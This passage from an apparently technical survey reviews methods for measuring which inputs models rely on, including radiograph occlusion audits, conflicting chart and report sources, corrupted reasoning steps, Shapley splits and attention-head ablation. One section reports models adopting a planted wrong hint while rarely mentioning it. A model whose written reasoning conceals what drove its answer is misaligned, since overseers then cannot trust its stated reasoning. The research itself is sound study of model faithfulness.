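None of this showed in the accuracy scores. On the questions that both answered, the text-only MedGemma came within 5.7 percentage points of Gemma-4-26B, the most accurate system, and it outscored both multimodal models built for medicine. It seems to have scored this well because it had a strong tendency to answer Yes. In a revised version of the paper, Lotfinia and colleagues report that it answered Yes to 92.6% of the questions about whether a finding was present. It scored 91.8% on a block of questions where the finding was always present, but no better than chance on a block where it was sometimes absent, once they weighted present and absent cases equally. On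 a second dataset, where No was more often correct, it did worse than always answering No would have.

The same tendency to answer Yes affected a comparison with radiologists. The first version found no significant difference in accuracy between the text-only model and a board-certified radiologist on 80 cases. The finding was present in all 80, so LLaVA-Med-7B would beat any radiologist by always answering Yes. The revised version used a balanced set of 200 cases, on which two radiologists scored 86% and 82% and the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

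Covering the relevant region can also understate how much a system uses the image. RAD-DINO has no other input, yet it changed only 6.4% of its correct answers when the region was covered, presumably because it relies on features spread across the whole radiograph. Two radiologists also kept most of their correct answers, changing 38% and 13% of them on the balanced set's positive cases. They had been told to judge from the rest of the image if the rectangle hid what they needed. Some of the boxes were also inaccurate. When two radiologists reviewed 120 boxes, one judged 58 accurate and the other 47. Boxes for an enlarged heart were always accurate, while those for fluid in the lungs almost never were.

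That makes the results for individual findings hard to interpret. Gemma-4-26B changed 63% of its correct answers on pneumonia when the rectangle covered the box, while four of the five image-using systems changed none of theirs on collapsed lung tissue. The second result could mean that those systems don't check for collapsed tissue, or that they can detect it from the image outside the box.

### Swapping in another patient's radiograph

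An answer that survives a same-label swap may still depend on the image, so the first version of the paper goes too far in treating such answers as ones the model could have reached without the particular image. A model that read every radiograph perfectly would give the same answer before and after the swap, since both images show the finding, and so would a model that ignored images. Suppose a model uses only the image and recognises pneumonia in 80% of the radiographs that show it, with independent errors (an invented figure). About 80% of its originally correct answers would survive the swap. The image-using systems in the audit kept 75 to 82%, roughly the same as this hypothetical model.

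Because a same-label swap keeps the question and the correct answer the same, a change in the model's answer shows that something in the image affects it, but not necessarily the finding.

The revised version swaps in a radiograph with the opposite label, which is more informative. A perfect reader would always change its answer, and a model that ignored the image never would. The systems that use the image kept about half of their correct answers. Lotfinia and colleagues also combine the two swaps into one score: the rate of Yes answers to replacement radiographs that show the finding minus the rate for those that don't. A model that answers from the question alone scores zero, however unbalanced the questions are. The test needs no boxes, so it works on any dataset with a label for each image. But patients with and without pneumonia differ in other ways, such as the tubes and devices visible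 on the film, and a model that responded to these would also pass.

### Contradicting one source and degrading it in steps

In the radiograph audit, the image competes only with the answer that the question itself suggests. With conflict items, the experimenter controls both sources. Besides the charts and reports described earlier, Ghosh and colleagues built conflicts from two sets of school arithmetic problems, GSM8K and SVAMP. They turned the text of one word problem into a picture and paired it with the written text of the next problem in the set. If the answer to the pictured problem is 18 and the answer to the written one is 3, the reply shows which problem the model solved. They left out pairs with equal answers and alternated which source they labelled A, in case the label or order influenced the choice.

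A single conflict shows which source won but not how strongly the model depends on either. Ghosh and colleagues therefore made one source gradually harder to read while leaving the other clean. They blurred the image and added noise in three steps of increasing severity, or deleted and replaced more and more characters in the text. They tracked the length-normalised margin m defined earlier, which is positive when the model favours the text's answer. From the clean version to the most degraded one, the two shifts are

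R_I = m(image degraded) − m(both clean)

R_T = m(both clean) − m(text degraded)

and the asymmetry between them is

A = R_T − R_I

Both shifts are positive when the model moves towards the source that stays clean. If A is positive, the model moves further when the text is degraded.

In the toy model's conflict case, the margin is +1. Degrading the chart until its evidence is 0 raises the margin to 2, so R_I = 1. Doing the same to the report lowers the margin to −1, so R_T = 2 and A = 1, which matches the greater weight on text. But if the garbled report still carries half its evidence, the margin falls only to 0, so R_T = 1 and A = 0, although the weights haven't changed. A therefore depends on both the weight the model gives each source and how much of each source's evidence the damage destroys.

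The next table gives the median results for GSM8K and for the charts. Because they are medians, A need not equal the difference between the two shifts.

| Model | Arithmetic R_I | Arithmetic R_T | Arithmetic A | Charts R_I | Charts R_T | Charts A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.06 | 1.19 | +1.11 | 2.96 | 1.69 | −1.22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.86 | 1.01 | +0.06 | 3.24 | 1.78 | −1.36 |
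| Idefics3-8B | 0.75 | 4.84 | +3.88 | 7.38 | 4.48 | −2.18 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.02 | 1.98 | +1.95 | 2.75 | 1.51 | −1.16 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.01 | 0.65 | +0.62 | 1.98 | 1.59 | −0.28 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.06 | 1.40 | +1.31 | 3.45 | 2.56 | −0.96 |

Shifts are measured as differences in average log-probability per token. For Qwen2-VL-2B on arithmetic, garbling the text made the text's answer about 3.3 times less probable per token relative to the image's answer, while blurring the image changed the same ratio by about 6%. Five of the six models shifted clearly more when the text was degraded. The exception, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had an asymmetry close to zero here and a negative one on SVAMP. On charts, all six models shifted more when the image was degraded.

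Four of the six models have an R_I near zero on arithmetic. Their margins barely depended on whether the pictured problem was legible, probably because the picture contributed little even when it was clean. The same models' margins changed a lot when the chart was blurred, so it would be a mistake to describe any of these models as simply preferring text or images.

Ghosh and colleagues tried to correct for unequal damage. They gave each model only the degraded source, measured how much accuracy it lost, and calculated how far the margin shifted per unit of lost accuracy. The pattern held, with five of six models more sensitive to text on arithmetic and all six more sensitive to the image on charts. However, they estimated each rate from only three levels of degradation, and accuracy on one source alone only roughly measures how much usable evidence is left. In another control, Ghosh and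 colleagues replaced the charts with pictures of plain tables containing the same numbers. All six models were still more sensitive to the image, so the reversal doesn't require bars and axes.

The written answers are a useful second check because they sometimes disagree with the margin. On the charts, they shifted in the same direction as the margins in the five models that gave enough usable answers, though InternVL2-8B, a further model, did not fit this pattern. The written answers of two closed models, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash, also moved away from the chart more than from the report. On 300 arithmetic conflicts, GPT-5.6-Luna shifted in the opposite direction, as most of the open models had. The direction of the effect is therefore not limited to small models.

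It remains unclear why the direction reverses. The arithmetic items contain two different problems, whereas the chart and the report answer the same question. The report also states its figure in words, while a chart has to be located and read. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate these differences. They also note that the open models have at most 8 billion parameters, that all the chart conflicts come from one benchmark, and that the two authors who checked the conflicts knew the purpose of the design. The prompt requires a single answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model detects the contradiction. Blurring a chart doesn't make it less accurate, so a model that relies less on a blurred chart is responding to legibility, not accuracy.

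### Editing written reasoning

A model's written reasoning is also an input, because the model reads its earlier steps when it produces the answer. Researchers can change one step and see whether the answer changes, but the edit may affect more than the reasoning. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models GSM8K problems with worked solutions and corrupted the first, middle or last third of the steps, for example by swapping plus for minus or adding one to each number.

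Corrupting the last third of each solution lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B by 76 percentage points. This doesn't by itself show that the final reasoning steps matter most, because the corruption also changes the number in the closing line, such as "The answer is 24". Garcia removed the answer line, kept all the reasoning, and repeated the test on the same 300 problems. Accuracy fell by 4 points, from 96% to 92%.

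He also tested the answer line directly, by putting a wrong answer after correct reasoning. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave that wrong answer in 63 to 100% of cases, Phi-4 (14 billion) in 30%, and the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 in about 1%. Smaller models apparently copied the stated answer, and the problem may be minor in larger ones. On 60 synthetic problems whose solutions don't state the answer at the end, corrupting the first third, which defines the quantities that later steps use, lowered accuracy by 77 points. So the same procedure can make either the beginning or the end of the reasoning look crucial, depending on how the solution is laid out.

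As controls for such experiments, Garcia recommends measuring accuracy on the question alone, recording where the solution states its answer, and corrupting every position instead of only one. The question-only test matters because a model that can solve the problem unaided may answer correctly even when the reasoning it was given is corrupted.

This difficulty affects *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), which tested three closed models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 medical exam questions. The researchers asked each model for an answer with reasoning, then redacted one reasoning step at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of the redactions changed the answer, and the paper concludes that the written steps often don't drive the models' predictions. However, the models had answered 86 to 92% of the questions correctly before any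 redaction, and they could work out a missing step again. The paper also describes the redaction as an edit to "the original question", so it is unclear how much of the earlier reasoning the models saw on the second attempt. Some of the changed answers may be ordinary variation between runs, since the models ran at their default settings.

Redacting steps seems to have done ChatGPT-5 slightly more harm than good, since its overall accuracy fell by 2 points. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that redaction helped more often than it hurt, because the share of wrong answers it corrected was 28 percentage points higher than the share of right answers it spoiled. But ChatGPT-5 had only 8 wrong answers to correct and 92 right ones to spoil. For the other two models, the difference between these shares was not statistically significant.

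A contradictory claim had a much larger effect on the same models. When Afolabi and colleagues added a hint that named a wrong option as correct, ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two almost never did. The interventions differ in that the hint supplies evidence for a different answer, while the redaction removes one step and leaves the question and the model's medical knowledge in place.

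## When two channels support the same answer

Redacting a reasoning step changes little when the model can work it out again. At worst, removal tests suggest that a model uses none of its channels.

### OR rules and AND rules

Suppose a chart and a report both support the answer 14.8, and a model follows an OR rule, giving that answer whenever it has at least one of them and never when it has neither. Removing either source alone doesn't change the answer because the other still supplies the figure, but removing both changes every answer. The answer is overdetermined, so someone who tested the channels one at a time would wrongly conclude that the model uses neither.

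A model with an AND rule answers 14.8 only if both sources supply it, perhaps because it requires one source to confirm the other. Removing either source then has the same effect on that answer as removing both.

Running all four combinations of channels distinguishes the two rules. Let Y be the outcome, either the answer (1 for 14.8, 0 for anything else) or the margin. The interaction is the joint effect of the channels minus the sum of their separate effects:

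interaction = Y(both) − Y(chart) − Y(report) + Y(neither)

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the joint effect between the channels. It adds them one at a time, records how much each changes the outcome when it arrives, and averages over every order. With two channels,

chart's share = ½ [Y(chart) − Y(neither)] + ½ [Y(both) − Y(report)]

The table works this out for four invented models. The first two rows count answers and the last two use margins.

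| Model | Y with neither, chart, report, both | Loss without chart | Loss without report | Loss without both | Interaction | Shapley shares (chart, report) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR rule | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| AND rule | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Toy model | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1, 2 |
| Chart as fallback | 0, 1, 2, 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.5, 1.5 |

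The OR and AND rules have the same Shapley split, even though losing the chart preserves the answer under OR and eliminates it under AND. A split is therefore hard to interpret without the interaction, which differs between the two rules.

The split also depends on how many copies of a source are in the prompt. If three documents are each enough for the answer, each gets a third, so duplicating one of two such documents lowers the original's share from a half to a third. Search tools often retrieve several documents that say much the same thing. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which computes Shapley values for retrieved documents, acknowledges that one step assumes the documents are independent, which is unrealistic when they all answer the same query. The exact calculation also needs a run for every subset of documents, or 8 runs for three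 documents and 1,024 for ten. *MaxShapley* (2025), a method for crediting the sources of a generated search answer, uses the exact calculation as its reference standard. This calculation divides credit reasonably, but it doesn't show which document the model used.

Whether an answer is overdetermined can depend on the outcome measure. In the toy model, each channel adds a fixed amount to the margin, so the channels don't interact in their effect on it, but the model's answer follows the OR rule when the sources agree.

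### Pre-emption

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains the problem with a standard example from philosophy, in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If the rocks hit it together, the breakage is overdetermined. Philosophers call it pre-emption if Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if she had missed.

In both versions, the bottle survives only if neither child throws. Because the four outcomes are identical, no calculation based on them can tell overdetermination from pre-emption. The "but-for" test, which asks whether the effect would have happened without the cause, fails in both versions. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) compares this test with a definition by Halpern and Pearl that also considers interventions on other variables. For example, one could hold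 back Billy's rock and then ask whether Suzy's made a difference.

A model would show pre-emption if it relied on the report and used the chart only when the report was missing. The last row of the table gives possible margins for such a model. Removing the report lowers the margin by 1 and removing the chart doesn't change it, yet the chart still gets a Shapley share of 0.5, because the share also counts the chart's effect when the report is absent. These margins don't prove pre-emption, because a model that added up the evidence from both sources but could not go above a margin of 2 would produce the same row.

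Mueller writes about components inside neural networks. If two neurons each push a third close to its maximum, switching off either one barely changes the third's activation, so a search that tests one neuron at a time will miss both. Researchers had already found pre-emption inside language models, where backup components take over from ablated ones. As of 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, since the effects of several components usually add up and each one remains measurable. An experimenter studying input channels can create the conditions for simultaneous overdetermination by putting the same fact in two channels.

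Mueller writes that single ablations would find the active cause and miss the backup. This is true when the backup replaces only part of the effect, as in the table's last row. But in the bottle example, single ablations miss both causes, because the bottle breaks whichever one is removed.

He recommends removing components in combination, and activating inactive components as well as ablating active ones. For input channels, this means both adding the chart to a prompt that has neither source and deleting it from one that has both. Only adding the chart has an effect under the OR rule, and only deleting it has an effect under the AND rule.

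### Documents that repeat what the model knows

When one channel is the model's stored knowledge, the "neither" condition is hard to run, because deleting a document from the prompt doesn't delete the same fact from the weights. This is a problem for context attribution methods, which score each passage's contribution to the answer, usually by removing passages and measuring how the answer's probability changes.

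Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, fine-tuned three open-weight models on a collection of cybersecurity documents. They then gave the models questions with six passages each, three from that collection and three from documents not used in the fine-tuning. Four attribution methods scored the passages, and a simple rule turned each score into a guess about whether the passage's content was also in the weights. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and changing the rule's threshold did not help.

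The labels may be part of the problem. They record which collection a passage came from, but the model may not have learned everything in the fine-tuning documents and may already have known some of the other material. Still, the scores changed largely as expected. Three of the four methods rely on the answer's probability, and their scores fell after fine-tuning.

The rankings of the passages changed too. Agreement between a model's rankings before and after fine-tuning was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. Trinh and colleagues count this as a failure because they think a passage that supports the answer should keep its score whether or not the model already knows the content. But a model that has learned to answer without a passage does rely on it less, in the sense that a removal test measures. A low score therefore doesn't show that the passage is irrelevant.

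Passages can also duplicate one another. For Qwen3-32B before fine-tuning, the three passages that the TracLLM method ranked highest were enough on their own to recover the entire accuracy gain from the context. Removing those three from the full context lost only 44% of the gain, so the remaining passages must have supplied much of what the model needed.

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, tried to identify the source of an answer from the model's internal vectors. They tested whether a model could recall a name in each of several Wikipedia passages unaided. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage, so the model had to answer from memory. If it couldn't, they left the name in, so the model had to read it. A linear probe distinguished the two cases at the first generated token, with an F1 score of about 0.92 on new examples.

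They then gave the models reading-comprehension questions the models could already answer, along with paragraphs that contained the answers. The probe classified 87.1% of the models' answers as coming from the context. Brink and colleagues conclude that models overwhelmingly default to the context when either source would be enough.

That conclusion needs support from an intervention. The models had answered all of these questions correctly without the paragraph, so the probe's reading can't mean that they needed it. They may have used only the paragraph, even though they could have answered from memory. They may also have used both, but the probe had no label for that because it was trained only on cases with a single source.

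The probe may also respond to the mere presence of the answer in the prompt. During training, the name was visible in every "context" example and missing from every "memory" example. Brink and colleagues checked for such shortcuts. When they paired known facts with irrelevant paragraphs, the probe still attributed 92% of the answers to memory, so it doesn't simply detect a paragraph. But when an unrelated paragraph happened to contain the answer's exact wording, the probe's score dropped to 0.724. Some of this drop could be because the model really did copy the answer from the paragraph.

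Changing the name in the paragraph would show whether the model's answer changes too. One could also shift the internal vectors along the probe's direction and see whether the model switches source. Without such a test, the 87.1% shows only that the model's internal state resembles its state when it has to read the answer.

### Factorial designs

A factorial design sets the content of each source independently and runs every combination, so the sources agree in some cases, disagree in others and, in some designs, one is missing. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) used this design to test 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. Before each multiple-choice question, a user and a document could each assert the correct answer, assert a wrong one or be absent. That makes nine combinations, or 13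 prompts once the four with two assertions appear in both orders.

They measured how far the assertions moved the model's answer probabilities from those for the bare question, in bits of KL divergence, where 0 means no change. The next table gives averages over all 27 models. The two "loss" columns are differences between their published averages.

| Dataset and assertion | User alone | Document alone | Both | Loss without user | Loss without document | Interaction |
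|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, correct | 1.63 | 1.72 | 1.74 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −1.61 |
| Commonsense, wrong | 4.45 | 5.65 | 5.84 | 0.19 | 1.39 | −4.26 |
| Arithmetic, correct | 2.05 | 2.14 | 2.16 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −2.03 |

The rows for correct assertions match the OR rule almost exactly. On the commonsense questions, either assertion alone moves the probabilities by more than 1.6 bits, but removing one of two matching assertions changes the shift by about 0.1 bits or less. A study that tested only single removals would have found that neither the user nor the document mattered.

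The measure would produce negative interactions even without the interference between sources that Li and colleagues infer from them. Once one correct assertion has made a model nearly certain, a second can't move its probabilities much further. KL divergence also doesn't measure the direction of a shift. If a correct user and a wrong document shift the probabilities equally in opposite directions, the shifts cancel and the interaction is strongly negative, even though both sources had their full effect. The interaction was most negative, at −5.22 bits, when the user was right and the document was wrong. Using the margin instead would avoid both problems.

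To compare the sources, they fitted a regression that predicts whether each answer is correct. Correct assertions from documents helped more than those from users in 39 of 54 combinations of model and dataset. But this preference depended heavily on order, because models gave more weight to whichever assertion was next to the question. On the commonsense questions, the median share of influence was 29% for the user and 22% for the document when the document came first, and 20% for the user and 36% for the document when the user came first.

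The regression has no term for interaction between user and document, so it assumes that each has the same effect on the log-odds whatever the other asserts. It also assigns an average share of 44% to the model's own knowledge, which the experiment didn't vary. Li and colleagues used whether the model got the bare question right as a predictor, but that result is also among the outcomes the regression predicts. That makes the 44% hard to compare with the other shares.

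Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, varied four sources in a workplace message thread: a senior authority, an outside institution, an analyst and a third party. Each supported either a positive or a negative view of some quantity, such as customer retention, and the model had to give one estimate. For each source s, they averaged the model's estimate ŷ over all the other conditions and calculated

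Δₛ = |E[ŷ | s positive] − E[ŷ | s negative]|

A source's share of total influence is its Δ divided by the sum of all four, so equal weighting would give each source 25%.

Across six models and three subjects, the analyst's share was 17 to 45% when the analyst made a bare claim. The share was above 25% in 13 of the 18 cases in the paper's table, although the paper's text gives a maximum of 25%. Adding a description of sound methods and valid statistics raised the share to between 44 and 92%. With the same methods and impossible statistics, such as a confidence interval far too narrow for the sample, the share was 40 to 95%.

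Because the design varies the sources independently, these shares can't come from a correlation between the analyst and the others. But they are averages, so a source that mattered only when outnumbered could get the same share as one that always mattered a little. Pradhan and Goley therefore use a second measure, which places the model's estimate on a scale from 0 (the average of the other sources) to 1 (the analyst's figure). When all four sources agree, the ends of the scale almost coincide, and Pradhan and Goley note that the measure can't separate reliance on the analyst from reliance on the consensus.

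### Does reliance under conflict carry over to agreement?

Brink and colleagues object that experiments with contradictory sources confound where an answer came from with how the model resolves a conflict. If a model detects two different figures, it may start assessing which source is more authoritative or easier to read, a step it doesn't need when the figures match.

When the chart and the report agree, it arguably often makes no practical difference which one the model used, because the answer is the same either way. People usually want to know what would happen if one of them were wrong, and in that case the two would conflict. This argument is weaker when someone wants to explain a particular answer or divide credit among the sources that support it.

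Experimenters can also test whether the results from conflicts carry over to agreeing sources. They can blank or blur one of two agreeing sources, which creates no contradiction, and measure the margin. In the toy model, the weights from conflicts predict the result exactly. Barua and colleagues' equation makes similar predictions for real models when the sources agree, but they fitted and tested it only on conflicts.

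The existing evidence is mixed. Brink and colleagues' probe, trained without any conflicts, also worked on conflict items, with a lower F1 score of 0.77 to 0.81. This suggests that some of the same internal signal is present in both situations, but it's only a correlation. In Pradhan and Goley's experiment, the analyst's methods and statistics had a strong effect when the analyst was alone and almost none when most of the other sources agreed. This doesn't clearly support the objection, because their measure also becomes less sensitive as agreement grows. They warn against comparing reliance across levels of agreement for that reason.

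## Ablating attention heads and other components

Redrawing a chart changes everything the model computes afterwards. With an open-weight model, an experimenter can instead keep the prompt the same and ablate (switch off) one part of the network, usually an attention head or an MLP layer. If the model then stops following one channel but otherwise behaves normally, it needed that part to follow the channel.

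A careful ablation study has six steps:

1. Choose a behaviour that shows which channel the model followed, such as its answers to conflict items.
2. Choose a continuous metric, usually the margin, because one head among a thousand rarely changes the answer.
3. Rank the components on a discovery set, a batch of items reserved for the search.
4. Ablate the highest-ranked components together, on items that played no part in the ranking. With hundreds of heads to choose from, a few will score well on any batch by luck.
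5. Ablate matched controls, meaning the same number of randomly chosen components, preferably from the same layers.
6. Test the ablated model on something that shouldn't depend on the channel.

Attention weights and probes can provide the ranking in step 3, but many recent studies use activation patching. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts, copies one component's output from the first run into the second, and measures how much the margin changes.

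### What to put in the component's place

Switching off a component means replacing its output a(x) on prompt x with something else, and each replacement corresponds to a different counterfactual.

| Ablation | Replacement for a(x) | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The component contributes nothing |
| Mean | E[a(X′)], its average over a reference set | The component does what it does on average, whatever the prompt |
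| Resample | a(x′), with x′ drawn at random from the reference set | The component has processed some other prompt |
| Counterfactual | a(π(x)), where π(x) is x with one thing changed | The component has processed the same prompt with, say, a different chart |
| Projection | a(x) − (a(x)·u)u, where u is a direction of length 1 | The component does what it normally does, except along u |
| Optimal | a*, the constant that disturbs the model's predictions least | The model does as well as it can without the component's information |

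In the projection formula, a(x)·u is how far the vector a(x) extends along u, so the subtraction removes the component along u and keeps the rest. Elazar and colleagues removed information from BERT this way.

The choice of replacement value can decide the result. Suppose one head in the toy model carries the report's whole contribution, which is +2 when the report supports 14.8 and −2 when it supports 11.8. In the conflict case, the margin is −1 + 2 = +1. Zeroing the head lowers the margin to −1, so the answer changes to 11.8. If three quarters of the reports in the reference set support 14.8, the head's mean output is +1, and mean ablation leaves a margin of 0, a tie. Resampling leaves the margin at +1 three quarters of the time and lowers it to −3 otherwise. If every report in the reference set supported 14.8, mean ablation would change nothing, and the head would appear to have no effect.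 The reference set therefore needs a balanced mix of channel contents.

Zero ablation may disrupt later layers even when the ablated head is irrelevant, because those layers have learned to work with the head's usual output (*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, 2024). In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) point out that an ablation deletes the information a component carried but may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. Optimal ablation minimizes spoofing by replacing the component's output with a constant, which starts at the mean and is adjusted until the ablated model's predictions are as close as possible to the original ones.

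"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage from the usual methods therefore came from the replacement value, not the loss of information. Optimal ablation still needs balanced data, because a constant fitted to items on which the report always wins would favour the report.

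### Heads that models need to answer from memory

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, tested five vision-language models with 3 to 10 billion parameters on pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. For each picture, they asked for the pictured colour ("What color is this strawberry here?") and the remembered colour ("What color is a strawberry usually?"). The models handled the first question well but answered the second correctly only 18 to 56% of the time, mostly because they reported the pictured colour. The analysis covers only the items on which a model answered both questions as asked.

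To find the heads behind this choice, Lietzow and colleagues ran each model on the same picture with both questions. They then copied one head's output at the last position of the prompt from one run (the source) into the other (the target). With m as the margin of the remembered colour over the pictured one, the restoration score is

R = (m_patched − m_target) / (m_source − m_target)

Suppose the margin is +4 with the "usually" question and −6 with the "here" question (invented figures). If copying a head's output from the "here" run into the "usually" run lowers the margin to +1, then R = (1 − 4)/(−6 − 4) = 0.3, so this one head moves the margin 30% of the way to −6.

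Lietzow and colleagues scored every head in both directions and combined the two scores with principal component analysis. Between 2.5 and 4.8% of heads were more than two standard deviations from the mean. About two thirds of these were "promoting" heads, whose copied output moved the margin towards the source run's answer. The others moved it the opposite way. The researchers then zeroed all the promoting heads together at the last position and counted how often the answer switched to the other colour.

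| Model | Usable items (of 467) | Heads zeroed | Remembered answers changed | Pictured answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 73 | 9 of 576 | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 212 | 21 of 784 | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 80 | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 121 | 8 of 208 | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 177 | 12 of 672 | 88.7% | 1.7% |

Testing the heads one at a time would have missed much of this, just as removing one input at a time misses overdetermined answers. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating any single head changed at most 9.4% of the remembered answers. No single-head ablation changed the answer on 85.5% of the items that the group ablation changed. PaliGemma 3B is less redundant, and ablating just one of its heads changed 58.7% of the answers.

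The heads also appear to do different jobs. Lietzow and colleagues converted the difference between a head's outputs under the two questions into a score for each token in the vocabulary. For a few heads in late layers, the pictured colour was among the 20 highest-scoring tokens on more than 80% of items. They call these writing heads, because they put the answer into the residual stream. Most of the other heads almost never did this. In the Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT models, the selected heads' share of attention on the image was about 0.2 higher for "here" than for "usually", so Lietzow and colleagues describe the earlier ones as routing heads that control which source the model uses. In the PaliGemma models, attention hardly changed with the question, so the evidence for routing is less direct and consists of heads that affect the answer without writing it.

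Colour is a narrow test, so they repeated the search on strange scenes, such as a snowplow clearing sand, where one question calls for "snow" and the other for "sand". The second search found 66 of the 74 promoting heads again. Zeroing the promoting heads from the second search changed 38 to 59% of the answers from memory and 4 to 14% of those from the picture. The difference was statistically significant in four of the five models, though each model had only 17 to 33 usable items.

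### Why the asymmetry is better evidence than lost accuracy

A drop in accuracy after an ablation may mean only that the ablation damaged the model. Accuracy also may not fall when the model is damaged. In *Process then Retrieve* (2026), ablating the 10 heads that contribute most to vision made a model's captions worse but raised its accuracy on questions from 68% to 72%.

Lietzow and colleagues zeroed the same heads on the same pictures and changed only the question. With the heads off, the models could still recognise the strawberry and say that it was blue. Their wrong answers were also specific, because the flip rate counts only changes to the answer that the other channel supports. General damage would have caused failures on the "here" question as well, and some errors unrelated to either source.

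General damage could still produce the asymmetry if remembered answers were more fragile. These models usually report the colour in the picture even when asked for the usual colour, so when they do answer from memory, the margin may be small enough for any disturbance to reverse. Zeroing random heads would test this, but Lietzow and colleagues report no such control. Some of their other ablations provide partial evidence. In one, they zeroed heads chosen by changing the picture and keeping the question fixed. This changed at most 3.8% of the remembered answers in the Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT models, so those answers were not fragile in general. It changed 26% and 36% in the two PaliGemma models, so fragility may explain part of the result there.

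This second selection also weakens the paper's broader claim that the models follow pictures by default and need special heads only to override them. In Qwen-VL 3B, ablating the heads chosen by changing the picture altered 40.6% of the pictured answers and 1.4% of the remembered ones, the reverse of the first result. The two other models without fragile answers showed the same reversal. These models evidently also need particular heads to answer from the picture, although pictured answers remained harder to disrupt overall.

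The paper also claims that the promoting heads are sufficient to restore the remembered answer. To show that, copying a head's output from the "usually" run into the "here" run would have to bring back the remembered colour, but this changed at most 2.6% of answers. The rates of 27 to 74% that the paper cites come from copying in the opposite direction, which removes the remembered answer, so they support necessity instead.

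Finally, Lietzow and colleagues selected and ablated the heads on the same items. This probably made little difference, because repeating the selection on four fifths of the items gave exactly the same promoting heads in 19 of 25 runs.

### Driving and resisting heads

Separate discovery items and random controls are both part of Jiang, Wu and colleagues' *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026). They gave five open-weight models questions with a false premise, such as one that takes for granted an object missing from the picture. Each question had a clean counterpart about the same picture without the premise. For each head h, they calculated

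I_h = m(conflict) − m(conflict, with h's output from the clean run)

where m is the log-probability of the answer the premise supports minus that of the answer the picture supports. They averaged this over 256 discovery items. They call the method path patching, though by this formula it is activation patching applied to one head at a time. If I_h is positive, the head's normal output pushes the model towards the false premise, and they call it a driving head. If it is negative, they call it a resisting head. The names describe effects on the margin and imply nothing about what the heads compute.

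In all five models, the total driving score was larger than the total resisting score, by a factor of 1.5 on average. The driving influence was also more spread out. The five strongest driving heads supplied 14% of the total driving score, while the five strongest resisting heads supplied 27% of the total resisting score.

Jiang and colleagues then zeroed heads while the models wrote answers to 500 held-out items, and a separate language model judged whether each answer followed the false premise. The share of answers that followed it fell in every model when they zeroed the driving heads, and rose when they zeroed the resisting heads. Zeroing the same number of random heads left the share near its baseline, averaged over five draws. Zeroing 30 heads from each group together gave a share between those of the two separate ablations, often close to or above the baseline.

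This partial cancellation is hard to explain as damage, because losing 60 heads should harm a model more than losing 30. Zeroing the resisting heads made the model follow false premises more often, which damage alone wouldn't do. A badly damaged model might instead stop following them because it no longer answers coherently.

The size of the effect varied between models. On questions about missing objects, zeroing the driving heads lowered premise-following from 69% to 43% in InternVL3-8B, but only from 29% to 23% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The same heads also affected responses to premises with a false attribute or relation. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, zeroing them lowered premise-following for false attributes from 65% to 33%.

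The random heads came from the whole network, whereas the driving and resisting heads were mostly in middle and late layers, so the controls don't rule out an effect of layer. However, layer alone can't explain why the driving and resisting heads have opposite effects, since they occupy similar layers. Jiang and colleagues used zero ablation because substituting mean values made the generated text unstable. The usual argument against zeroing would lead us to expect the opposite, so it's worth trying both methods.

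They also measured accuracy on clean questions, but only for a version that zeroes the driving heads when a detector signals a conflict. Accuracy stayed within 2 percentage points of the original in three models and fell by 5 and 6 points in the other two. Clean questions contain no conflict, so the detector should not trigger ablation on most of them, and these figures probably understate how much permanent ablation would lower accuracy.

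### Steering heads, and choosing random controls

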